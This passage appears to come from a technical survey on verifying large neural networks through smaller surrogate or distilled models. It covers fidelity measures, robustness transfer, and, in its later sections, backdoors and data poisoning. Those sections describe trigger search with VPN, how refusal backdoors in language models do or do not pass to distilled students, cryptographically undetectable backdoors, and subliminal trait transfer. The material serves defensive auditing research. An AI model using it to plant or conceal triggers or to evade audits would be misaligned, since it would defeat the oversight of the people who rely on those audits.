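A small model can also make it cheaper to test a large one without replacing it. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a large language model answers incorrectly on a fixed pool of questions. Grading every answer may be expensive, especially if people have to do it, so the method grades only some answers and uses a smaller language model to help predict which answers are wrong.

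Suppose a pool has four questions, and a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. The large model's true results are 1, 0, 0, 1, an error rate of 0.5. The surrogate predicts 1, 0, 0, 0, an error rate of 0.25. The method picks a question at random, grades the large model's answer, and adds the difference between the true result and the prediction to 0.25. For the first three questions the difference is 0, so the estimate stays at 0.25. For the fourth it is 1, so the estimate is 1.25. Each of the four possible estimates is wrong, but their average is 0.5, the true error rate.

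The predictions don't bias the result, however bad they are, but worse predictions make the estimates vary more, so more grading is necessary. The method can also grade some questions more often than others and weight the differences to compensate. It combines the estimates into an interval that contains the true error rate with at least 95% probability, even if the evaluator keeps checking the interval and stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

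The experiments used surrogates with 7 or 8 billion parameters for much larger targets, most with around 70 billion. The table shows the median number of graded answers needed for an interval 0.05 wide.

| Question set | Size of pool | Standard method | *CELEUS* without surrogate or targeted sampling | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
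| AG News, topics | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the standard one, but much of this reduction came from better statistics. The surrogate and the targeted choice of questions together cut the remaining number by 18% to 37%. The method reduces only the grading, since the large model still answers every question in the pool. The guarantee for questions outside the pool also assumes that the pool is a random sample of them and that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool. An interval of this width is useful for measuring average accuracy but far too wide to rule out rare failures.

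Ma and Zhao examine when a surrogate can reduce the number of real experiments needed for a certified result. They prove that checking whether a surrogate ranked two candidates correctly takes as many experiments as comparing the candidates without the surrogate. For a fixed list of candidates with no shared structure, a surrogate can't reduce the number of experiments needed to certify the best one.

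An audited surrogate can help when a search can generate any number of candidates and needs only some good ones. In a benchmark of 15,625 image classifier designs, a search that used an audited surrogate to choose which designs to evaluate found designs in the top 1% with 25 times fewer evaluations than random search. The reduction was 14-fold for a batch of 100 designs when training and auditing the surrogate were counted. Each chosen design still got a real evaluation. Verifying one given target is more like working from a fixed list of candidates, because no other network can take its place if the surrogate is wrong about it.

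An audit also applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. When Ma and Zhao changed the images used to judge the designs, they repeated the audit, which again took 120 evaluations. A sample of agreement between a student and its teacher has the same limit, so engineers who update either model have to draw a new sample.

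## How closely small models follow large ones in practice

Testing agreement on a sample of inputs is useful only if the two models agree on nearly all of them, since the teacher may violate a property proved for the student wherever they differ. Researchers have measured this agreement in several ways, and it is usually much lower than verification would need.

### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, while *accuracy* is how often a model gives the correct answer. Most people who distill a model want a small one that works well, so they mainly report accuracy. They are happy with a student that is right where its teacher is wrong, but for verification each such input counts as a disagreement.

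A difference in accuracy limits fidelity. If one model is right on 95% of inputs and another on 55%, they disagree on at least 40%, because the first must be right where the second is wrong on at least that many. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, however. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

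Two models can also agree often without either having learned from the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. To correct for this, they distilled a second student in the same way from a different teacher and compared both students with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

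A sampling bound on how often a student agrees with its teacher is valid whatever the reason they agree. But properties are often violated on inputs that the teacher gets wrong, and the overall agreement rate may be a poor measure of agreement on those inputs. If a teacher is right on 90% of inputs and its student agrees with it on 90%, the student may have copied all of the teacher's correct answers and none of its mistakes.

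### Students that could match their teachers but don't

On an easy task, distillation can copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, to about 85% accuracy, and distilled it into a student with the same architecture. With enough distillation images, the student chose the same class as its teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have reproduced most of the teacher's errors.

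The same approach failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, so the student could have matched the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. Adding synthetic training images raised their agreement on test images, but it stayed below 80%. When the teacher averaged the confidences of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. Even if that student were proven never to choose a forbidden class, the teacher could still choose that class on up to 14% of test images.

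Making the student larger barely improved its agreement with such groups. Agreement was also low with a different architecture, with a larger set of photographs and with film reviews instead of images. The two main remaining explanations were that the student is trained on too few of the teacher's answers to determine the teacher's behavior on other inputs, or that training fails to make the student match even the answers it is trained on.

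The second explanation mattered more. With 50,000 generated images added, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of its training inputs. When the researchers instead rotated, flipped and recolored the training images, agreement on those images fell to 60%. More varied training inputs helped the student match its teacher on new images but made the training problem harder to solve.

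To find out why, Stanton and colleagues distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into a student with the same architecture. The student matched its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mix, the student still ended up matching poorly. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, and agreement on test images stayed at 77%.

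So a good copy existed, but training didn't find it unless it started nearby. This fits the earlier finding that equivalence is easier to prove for pruned and rounded copies, which are made from their teachers' weights, than for distilled students. Starting nearby is of little use for building surrogates, though, because a student that starts from a blend with the teacher's weights needs the teacher's architecture, so it is no smaller.

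Two networks with the same weights can make different predictions if their batch normalization layers store different statistics from the data they have processed. The researchers therefore had to replace the network's batch normalization layers for this experiment.

The students' confidences also differed from the teacher's. For the ResNet-20 students, the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of confidences is from another, was 0.84 on test images. A student would produce the same value if the teacher were certain of every answer and the student gave each of those answers a confidence of about 43%.

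### Better students are not always closer copies

When Stanton and colleagues distilled a single ResNet-56 into another, the student trained on the least data was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some inputs. Adding data made the student agree with the teacher more but reduced its accuracy.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) partly revise this picture by varying how much data the student gets. They trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the teacher's data, the student trained on the teacher's outputs reached 61% accuracy and the one trained on labels reached 35%. With all the data, the gap was two percentage points.

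They also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the label-trained student did. The larger this difference, the more distillation improved accuracy. They conclude that following the teacher accounts for most of the benefit, at least when data is scarce. But agreement never reached 100%, and verification requires much closer agreement with the teacher than is needed to beat a label-trained student.

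Some of their other results imply a lot of disagreement. One experiment used a large pretrained network as the teacher, with only its last layer retrained for the task. The teacher classified 55.0% of car photographs correctly and its distilled student 73.8%, so the two must have chosen different classes on at least 18.8% of the images. The distillation was successful, but the student would be a poor surrogate for its teacher.

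In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found little connection between a student language model's performance and its agreement with its teacher. They distilled models with up to 14 billion parameters into students with 0.5 to 7 billion, and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students by up to 10% on average. Some small students gave the same final answer as their teacher in up to 94.5% of cases on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

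The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between how often students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On six sets of mathematical problems, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. The strongest was on MultiArith, where better students tended to agree less with their teachers. On eight commonsense tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant.

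The negative correlations don't necessarily mean that copying the teacher hurts, because student size alone could produce part of the pattern. Agreement after distillation fell as students got larger, larger students tend to solve more problems, and the correlations seem to pool students of different sizes. Correlations within each student size would be more informative. Still, these results don't support using a student's test score as a substitute for measuring fidelity.

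### Confidence

Two models can choose the same class with different confidence, and some of the links in earlier sections depend on confidence. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, tested whether students keep their teachers' confidence. The teacher was BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, trained separately for six tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The students were versions of TinyBERT with either six layers and 67 million parameters or four layers and 14.5 million.

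Vengertsev and Sherman compared the teacher's and student's confidence on each input, because differences on individual inputs can cancel out in an average. They squared each difference, averaged the squares and took the square root. They counted confidence as preserved if this *spread* was at most 0.05 on the training data. If the teacher is 90% confident on one input and 60% on another, and the student is 60% confident on the first and 90% on the second, their averages are identical although they differ by 30 percentage points on both inputs.

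The six-layer student passed three of the six tasks. The researchers then adjusted the training settings for the other three until it passed those too.

| Task | Spread on training data | On new data | Training data, after retuning | New data, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 0.026 | 0.046 | not retuned | not retuned |
| QQP, same question or not | 0.049 | 0.055 | not retuned | not retuned |
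| QNLI, inference | 0.049 | 0.079 | not retuned | not retuned |
| CoLA, correct sentences | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.093 |
| RTE, inference | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.084 |
| MRPC, same meaning or not | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

The four-layer student failed on all six tasks, and retuning it on three of them did not bring it below the threshold on any.

Vengertsev and Sherman tested on training data because a model's confidence is known to be unreliable on inputs far from the data it was trained on. For transfer, the results on new data matter more, and only the sentiment student stays below 0.05 on new data. Retuning helped much more on the training data than on new data. On CoLA, it cut the spread by a third on the training data but by only 5% on new data.

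The paper also proves that the spread must be small if the student's final training loss is small, because turning scores into confidences with softmax never moves two models further apart. If the squared distance between the models' scores averages 0.0025 over the training inputs, the spread on those inputs is at most √0.0025 = 0.05. This explains why better training settings help, but the bound covers only the inputs in the training loss.

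A small spread also allows large differences on some inputs. With two possible answers, confidence is never below 50%, so two models that choose the same answer can differ by at most 0.5. If they differ by that much on 1% of inputs and not at all on the rest, the spread is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05, which passes. In general, the share of inputs on which the confidences differ by d or more is at most

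(spread/d)².

A spread of 0.05 guarantees that at most 6.25% of the measured inputs have a difference of 0.2 or more. This bound is useful for most inputs, but it does not establish ε-equivalence. The measure also excludes inputs where the two models choose different answers, so the disagreement rate has to be added separately.

Vengertsev and Sherman call the student an "implicit abstraction" of its teacher. Unlike the merged networks described earlier, it is not an over-approximation.

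### Robustness has mostly been studied in the other direction

Most research on robustness in distillation is about whether a robust teacher produces a robust student. Verifying a surrogate requires the opposite inference, from a robust student to a robust teacher. Evidence that robust teachers produce robust students does not support that inference, because a student can become robust for reasons unrelated to its teacher.

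Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, using ordinary distillation and a new method, ARD. ARD trains the student to give the same outputs on an attacked image as its teacher gives on the original. The table shows the percentage of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, that each model classified correctly under attack.

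| Teacher | Teacher under attack | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, trained for robustness | 56.6 | 21.7 | 50.4 |
| ResNet18, trained for robustness | 44.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |

With ordinary distillation, the more robust teacher produced the less robust student. On CIFAR-100, one student withstood only 1.3% of attacks, compared with 28.4% for its teacher. The outcome also depended heavily on training details. For example, raising the weight on the correct labels from 0 to 0.05 cut one student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%.

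The ARD column is the most relevant to verification. One student withstands attacks on 44.6% of images but came from a kind of teacher that withstands none, and two almost equally robust students came from teachers whose robustness differed by 12 points. Inferring a teacher's robustness from its ARD student's would give a badly wrong answer in the last row. In the input-gradient alignment experiments in the previous section, one student was also far more robust than its teacher.

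This happens because ARD runs the teacher only on unaltered images, so the student learns nothing about what the teacher does on attacked ones. Goldblum and colleagues also tried training the student on the teacher's outputs for attacked images, which would have made it a more faithful copy near those images, but the student became less accurate and less robust.

More recent methods train students that a verifier can certify. The 2026 paper *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* pairs each student with a teacher that has the same seven-layer architecture and was trained against attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly on unchanged images, under a standard set of attacks, and provably for all changes of the given size. The researchers tested provable robustness on only the first 500 test images because verifying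 the teachers took so much computation.

| Largest change per pixel | Model | Unaltered | Under attack | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Student | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |

The teacher withstood the attacks on more images than the student did, but the verifier could rarely prove that no other attack would succeed, so the teacher's 1.2% doesn't mean that it is fragile. Someone might want to use the student as a surrogate in this situation, but the student's certificates don't extend to the teacher without a proven link. At the larger change size, the two networks' accuracies differ enough that they must choose different classes on at least 23% of unaltered images.

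The student and teacher networks are the same size, so the student is easier to verify because of its training, which penalizes loose bounds, and not because of its size. This is useful for building a verifiable model, but the teacher lacks the feature that makes the student verifiable.

Melis and colleagues train the student with a loss that has two separate parts. The first pushes the student's outputs on attacked images toward the teacher's outputs on the originals. The second computes guaranteed bounds on the student's outputs and compares them with the correct labels, without using the teacher. In their tests, this method gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features.

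Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, explain why strong teachers can harm their students. They counted the training images that a given architecture never learned to classify robustly in any of 60 training runs covering six training methods. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. So at least 7,420 images were classified robustly by at least one WideResNet but by no MobileNetV2.

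The researchers' explanation is that robust classification of these images depends on features that the small network can't represent. They prove this for a simplified two-layer student that can't represent one useful feature. If the teacher uses that feature and makes confident predictions on the images that contain it, the student can match that confidence only by memorizing random noise in those images. The noise doesn't recur in new images, so the student loses robustness. A teacher whose predictions on these images are less confident causes less harm. The researchers therefore recommend choosing teachers by how uncertain their predictions are on the images that the student can't learn.

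This also limits what a student's failures show about its teacher. In the simplified model, the harmful teacher is robust and relies on a real feature, so a fragile student may have a robust teacher. Goldblum and colleagues showed that the reverse can also happen. A more direct test for verification would be to distill many teachers of known robustness in the same way and check whether the students' certificates predict which teachers are robust. None of these studies was designed to do that.

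### Away from the training data

Most of these measurements use test inputs similar to the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined what happens when the inputs differ from that data. They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including strings of balanced brackets and code completion, and built simplified versions of them. Their methods included keeping only the directions in which a model's internal values vary most and grouping similar internal values together.

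The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on inputs like those in training, but matched them less well on inputs that required the model to apply what it had learned to new structures. Often the original still worked when its simplified version failed, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalized. In other cases, the simplified version generalized better than the original.

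A small example shows how a close match can break down. Suppose the target computes

t = x₁ + 5x₂,

and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. A simplification that keeps only what varies gives s = x₁, which matches the target perfectly on any number of similar test inputs. At x₂ = 1, however, the outputs differ by 5. The test data contains no trace of this difference, so a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't find it.

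These simplified models are built directly from the original's weights, so inheriting weights doesn't prevent a surrogate from diverging on unfamiliar inputs. If the surrogate generalizes worse than the target, the verifier tends to report spurious counterexamples, but if it generalizes better, the verifier may prove a property that the target violates. Agreement on familiar inputs doesn't show which will happen.

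Engineers often want formal proofs for unusual inputs, because ordinary tests already cover the common ones. An aircraft controller's domain may include combinations of speed and distance that almost never occur in flight, and measured agreement is weakest there. For a controller with only a few inputs, engineers can prove equivalence over the whole range. The check of the distilled ACAS Xu students in an earlier section found one student that violated the tighter bound. For images or text, engineers would have to collect unusual inputs and measure agreement on them separately.

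### Reasons for the outputs

Two models may give the same output for different reasons. Suppose that in a set of product reviews, every positive review has five stars and contains the word "great", and no negative review has either. One model may use only the word and another only the stars. They will agree on every review in the set, but disagree on a one-star review that contains "great".

*Attribution* methods look for such differences by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *Prediction fidelity* is how well the surrogate's outputs match the target's, and *attribution fidelity* is how well their attribution scores match. A June 2026 study of surrogate fidelity measured both for eleven language models using r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the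 median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions.

Typically, one model's outputs accounted for about 72% of the variation in another model's outputs, but its attributions accounted for less than half of the variation in the other model's attributions. A surrogate can therefore predict a target's answers fairly well but be much worse at showing which parts of the question those answers depend on.

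The study also compared attention patterns, which record how much a transformer draws on each part of the text when it processes another. These patterns were similar across models but barely predicted the attributions. Similar attention is therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same information.

A high r² doesn't bound the difference between outputs either. If the surrogate's scores for three inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the target's are 10, 20 and 30, r² is 1, although the scores differ by up to 27. An auditor can use such a surrogate to predict which inputs will score highest, but can't assume that a limit proved for the surrogate's scores also holds for the target's.

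Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers write out before their answers. They used BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. On mathematical problems, the rank correlation between this score and the student's performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, ranked the models in almost the same order as BLEU did. A student that gets the right answers may therefore write quite different steps from its teacher's. These scores compare only the text, and either model's text may be a poor guide to how it computed its answer.

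Whether a property about a model's reasons transfers from surrogate to target depends on how the property is stated. "Changing the applicant's postcode never changes the loan decision" concerns only inputs and outputs, so if it holds for the surrogate, it also holds for any target with the same top-1 output across the whole domain. Even identical outputs wouldn't transfer the property "the model has no component that represents the postcode", because it concerns the model's internal structure.

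### Which agreement supports which transfer

None of these measurements establishes a link between the two models that holds on every input. Some support weaker conclusions, provided the sample was new to the student and resembles the inputs in use.

| Measured agreement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | Disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates | Whether the models share any mistakes |
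| Same class on a share of new inputs | A limit on how often the target breaks a proved rule about the chosen class | Margins, nearby inputs and unfamiliar inputs |
| Small spread in confidence | A limit on how often confidences differ by a given amount, where the classes match | The largest difference on any single input |
| Similar accuracy under attack | Very little, since each model may be robust around different images | Whether the target is robust where the surrogate is |
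| High r² for outputs | Predictions of which inputs the target will score high or low | Any fixed limit on the target's scores |
| Similar attributions | Suggestions for which input changes to test on the target | Whether the target's decision is unaffected by other changes |

Several of these measures can be combined to support a limited conclusion about the teacher. For example, if a student and its teacher choose the same class on 98% of new inputs, and their confidences differ by 20 percentage points or more on at most 3% of all those inputs, then both conditions hold on at least 95%. If a verifier has also proved that the student never chooses a certain class with more than 70% confidence, then whenever the teacher chooses that class on those 95% of inputs, its confidence is below 90%. This doesn't identify which inputs make up the other 5%.

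## Flaws found on the surrogate and flaws it does not show

An auditor can confirm a counterexample from the surrogate by running the target on it, but can't confirm a proof this way. A surrogate that matches its target on only 95% of inputs can therefore still help find flaws, even though its proofs don't carry over. If only one in twenty of its counterexamples also works on the target, the auditor has to try about 20 on average to find a flaw in the target, and that flaw is real however badly the two models match on other inputs.

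### Solving for a trigger

A *backdoor* is a flaw that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers often plant backdoors by *poisoning* the training data with examples that pair the trigger with that answer.

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses verifiers to search image classifiers for triggers. A network counts as poisoned if some patch, pasted at the same position into every image in a test set, makes the network assign all but at most k of them to one particular class. Finding such a patch may be hard, but checking one takes only one run of the network per image.

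VPN works on one test image, one patch position and one class at a time. It treats the pixels under the patch as unknowns and keeps the rest of the image fixed. The solver looks for pixel values that make the network choose the given class. If it finds some, VPN pastes the patch into the other test images. If the patch fails on more than k of them, VPN rules out those exact pixel values and runs the solver again. A 3×3 patch fits into a 24×24 image in 22 × 22 = 484 positions, so with ten classes there are 4,840 searches per image.

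When a network is too large for the solver, VPN trains a smaller one on the same data. If the data is poisoned, both networks should learn the backdoor, so a trigger found on the small network is worth trying on the large one. The surrogate learns from the training data rather than from the large network's outputs, so it is not a distilled student.

Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with training data poisoned so that a white square in the bottom right corner means "7". Their surrogates were two fully connected networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, and their targets were two convolutional networks. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified as "7" when the researchers added a patch found by the solver.

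| Patch found on | 10-neuron layers | 20-neuron layers | Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | Convolutional, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-neuron layers | 95.7 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 39.9 |
| 10-neuron layers | 96.7 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 68.6 |
| 10-neuron layers | 96.7 | 93.7 | 64.4 | 80.1 |
| 20-neuron layers | 97.3 | 94.7 | 70.2 | 81.1 |

Only about a tenth of the images are actually sevens, so even 39.9% is a serious flaw. But the planted white square works on about 99% of images for both convolutional networks. The solver found other patches, with different pixel values and sometimes in different places. Blocking only those patches would leave the planted square working.

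The researchers also poisoned a set of traffic sign images so that a small logo means "turn right". The solver took 5,108 seconds to find a patch for the surrogate, the smaller of two convolutional networks. The patch worked on just over 30% of test images on the surrogate and on 60% on the larger network. An auditor who discarded every patch that worked on less than half of the images on the surrogate would have missed it.

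### Patches in clean networks

Finding a trigger doesn't show that anyone planted it, because ordinary training can leave a weakness that works much like a backdoor. Sun and colleagues also trained all four digit-recognition networks on clean data, and VPN still found a patch that made the two fully connected networks classify 57.3% and 68.2% of images as "2".

Patches found on the clean fully connected networks did not transfer to the clean convolutional ones, so in this experiment transfer to the target distinguished poisoned data from clean data. The researchers suggest that a weakness in a clean network depends more on the network's structure, which the two kinds don't share. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few patches and one set of images. The researchers report no clean control for the traffic signs, where both networks were convolutional. The patch that worked on 60% of those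 images shows a flaw in the larger network, but the flaw may come from the poisoning or be an ordinary weakness.

### When the search finds nothing

VPN can also return the verdict "poisoning free". A trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images, so if an exhaustive search finds no trigger starting from any of k + 1 images, no such trigger exists.

As published, however, the algorithm can return "poisoning free" without a proof, because it treats a time-out as if the solver had shown that no patch works. Time-outs are hard to avoid. One of the ten classes is the image's own, which the original pixels already produce, so the solver always finds an answer for that class. VPN then has to rule out pixel values one combination at a time, and nine pixels with 256 shades each have about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations. Testing each class only on images of other classes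 would avoid this problem. VPN found a patch in the clean networks too, and the researchers report no case in which it returned "poisoning free".

Even a complete proof would cover only the surrogate. Sun and colleagues write that one could use theories of how attacks transfer between networks to calculate a condition under which the target is also free of poisoning, but they don't derive one. They also mention over-approximations, such as the merged networks of Elboher and colleagues, for which proofs do carry over to the target.

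For an ε-equivalent surrogate, the 2ε rule gives such a condition. For each class an attacker might want, there must be k + 1 images of other classes on which, for every position and content of the patch, some other class leads the attacker's class by more than 2ε on the surrogate. The ε-equivalence must hold on every patched version of those images. This domain is small because only nine pixels vary at a time, but that also makes the target easier to verify directly. Since the best tools already settle single-pixel problems for VGG-16, a surrogate may no longer be necessary for small patches, although 4,840 searches per image is still a lot.

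VPN also assumes that a small network learns the same backdoor from poisoned data as a large one. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested a similar assumption on language models. Their teacher models had 3 or 4 billion parameters and a backdoor that made them refuse requests that ended in a rare string. The researchers trained smaller models from the same families on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. Some learned from a teacher's outputs and others from human-written answers, with the refusal as the answer to prompts containing the string.

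Llama and Gemma models with a billion parameters still learned the backdoor when trained on the poisoned data without a teacher, and refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained the same way, refused only about 10%, no more than when the prompt ended in an unrelated string. With a teacher, it refused 95%. The large Qwen models refused more than 99% of triggered prompts, but an auditor who trained the small one without a teacher would probably have missed the backdoor.

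Even when a student learns its teacher's backdoor, the two may respond to different triggers. The Gemma teachers refused wherever the string appeared in the request, but their students refused only when it came at the end. One could correctly prove that such a student ignores the string in the middle of a request, but the claim would be false for its teacher.

### Why a student may lack its teacher's backdoor

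An auditor who doesn't have the target's training data may instead distill a surrogate from the target's outputs. If a clean target and a backdoored one give identical outputs on every input in the distillation data, distillation with the same random choices produces the same surrogate from both, because it uses nothing else about the target. No proof about that surrogate can show which target it came from.

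A rare trigger makes this situation likely. If one ordinary input in a billion contains the trigger, a million random training inputs have only a 0.1% chance of including it. The auditor could add inputs that contain the trigger, but only if they know or guess what it is.

Real backdoors may also slightly change a teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, so whether students inherit them is partly an empirical question. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), teachers with standard backdoors showed the planted behavior on about 20% of triggered prompts. Students distilled on clean instructions showed it on less than 6% of triggered prompts, but also on up to 4.3% of prompts without a trigger, so little of the first rate is evidence of a backdoor.

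Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that whether a backdoor transfers from teacher to student depends on what the student is trained on. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. They trained some students on text the teacher wrote and others to match the teacher's probability for each possible next word. None of the training data contained examples of the backdoor. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best.

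| Student | Size compared with teacher | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Smaller | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | Same | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Smaller | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The teacher's text contains only the words it produced, while its probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. If the backdoor raises the chance of a refusal on ordinary prompts from 0.01% to 0.1%, refusals will still rarely appear in the text used to train a student, but training on the probabilities gives the student a faint signal from every prompt.

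In both families, the smaller student inherited much less of the backdoor than the student that was the same size as the teacher. This is a problem for verification, which needs small surrogates. Even the smallest student here is far larger than any model a verifier can handle.

The teachers' knowledge of test questions passed to students more easily than a backdoor did. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and distilled them into students using unrelated text, the students' average score rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. The researchers' explanation is that this training changes a teacher's outputs on many inputs, while a backdoor changes little when its trigger is absent. A surrogate is therefore more likely to reproduce a fault that affects most of the target's behavior than one that appears only under a rare condition.

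### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that choosing the queries to the target more cleverly can't solve this problem against every attacker. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key for changing any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

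Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, the classifier produced by any training procedure can be backdoored so that an efficient algorithm without the key has only a negligible probability of finding any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

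Suppose an auditor uses any efficient method to choose queries and train a surrogate on the answers. If the auditor runs the method on the backdoored classifier and again on the original, with the same random choices, the two runs will almost certainly produce the same surrogate. They can diverge only after a query on which the classifiers differ. If such a query were at all likely, the method would be an efficient way to find a difference, which the theorem rules out.

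A verifier that examines only this surrogate will then reach the same verdict in both cases, however much computing power it has. If the original classifier is robust, the surrogate may be provably robust too, even though every input to the backdoored classifier has a nearby version that changes its decision. Testing agreement on more samples won't reveal the difference.

Access to the weights may help, since the general construction isn't designed to hide the backdoor from someone who inspects them. But for two simple kinds of network that use randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even the weights and training data don't reveal whether there is a backdoor. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern hidden in random data, a problem known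 as sparse PCA.

These results also limit direct verification. Under the same assumptions, no efficient verifier can both certify the honestly trained networks of one of these kinds as robust and never certify a network wrongly. Such a verifier would have to reject the backdoored networks, so its verdicts would distinguish them from the honestly trained ones, which these results rule out.

However, a backdoor in the target cannot lead to a false proof of robustness if the merged network over-approximates the target. The merged network then also allows the target's behavior on triggered inputs, so a correct verifier cannot prove it robust on a domain that includes those inputs. The verifier will return a counterexample or run out of time.

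The theorems concern a trainer who controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attack works only if training can learn the trigger condition from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training.

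This supports VPN's use of the original training data, but it doesn't guarantee that a much smaller network will learn the condition. It also doesn't help a defender who has only the finished model and has never seen a triggered input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defense that doesn't require finding the backdoor. It averages the classifier's outputs over copies of each input with random noise added, which cancels the effect of any change an attacker makes to the input that is much smaller than the noise. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

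### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits from training data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, a language model instructed to love owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on this experiment.

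Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could spread in the same way. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences from those teachers. On prompts with female names, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time and the teachers 95.5%. Neither answered in French on any other prompts.

These students learned from the teachers' probabilities. A student trained only on the numbers needed 50 times as much data and reached at most 17.0%. The amount of data may be one reason Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer of their backdoors through number sequences.

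Dubiński and colleagues also tried different base models. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated instructions. The Nemotron model's accuracy at counting letters was 9.8% before this training and 9.5% after. Direct training on letter counting raised it to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task.

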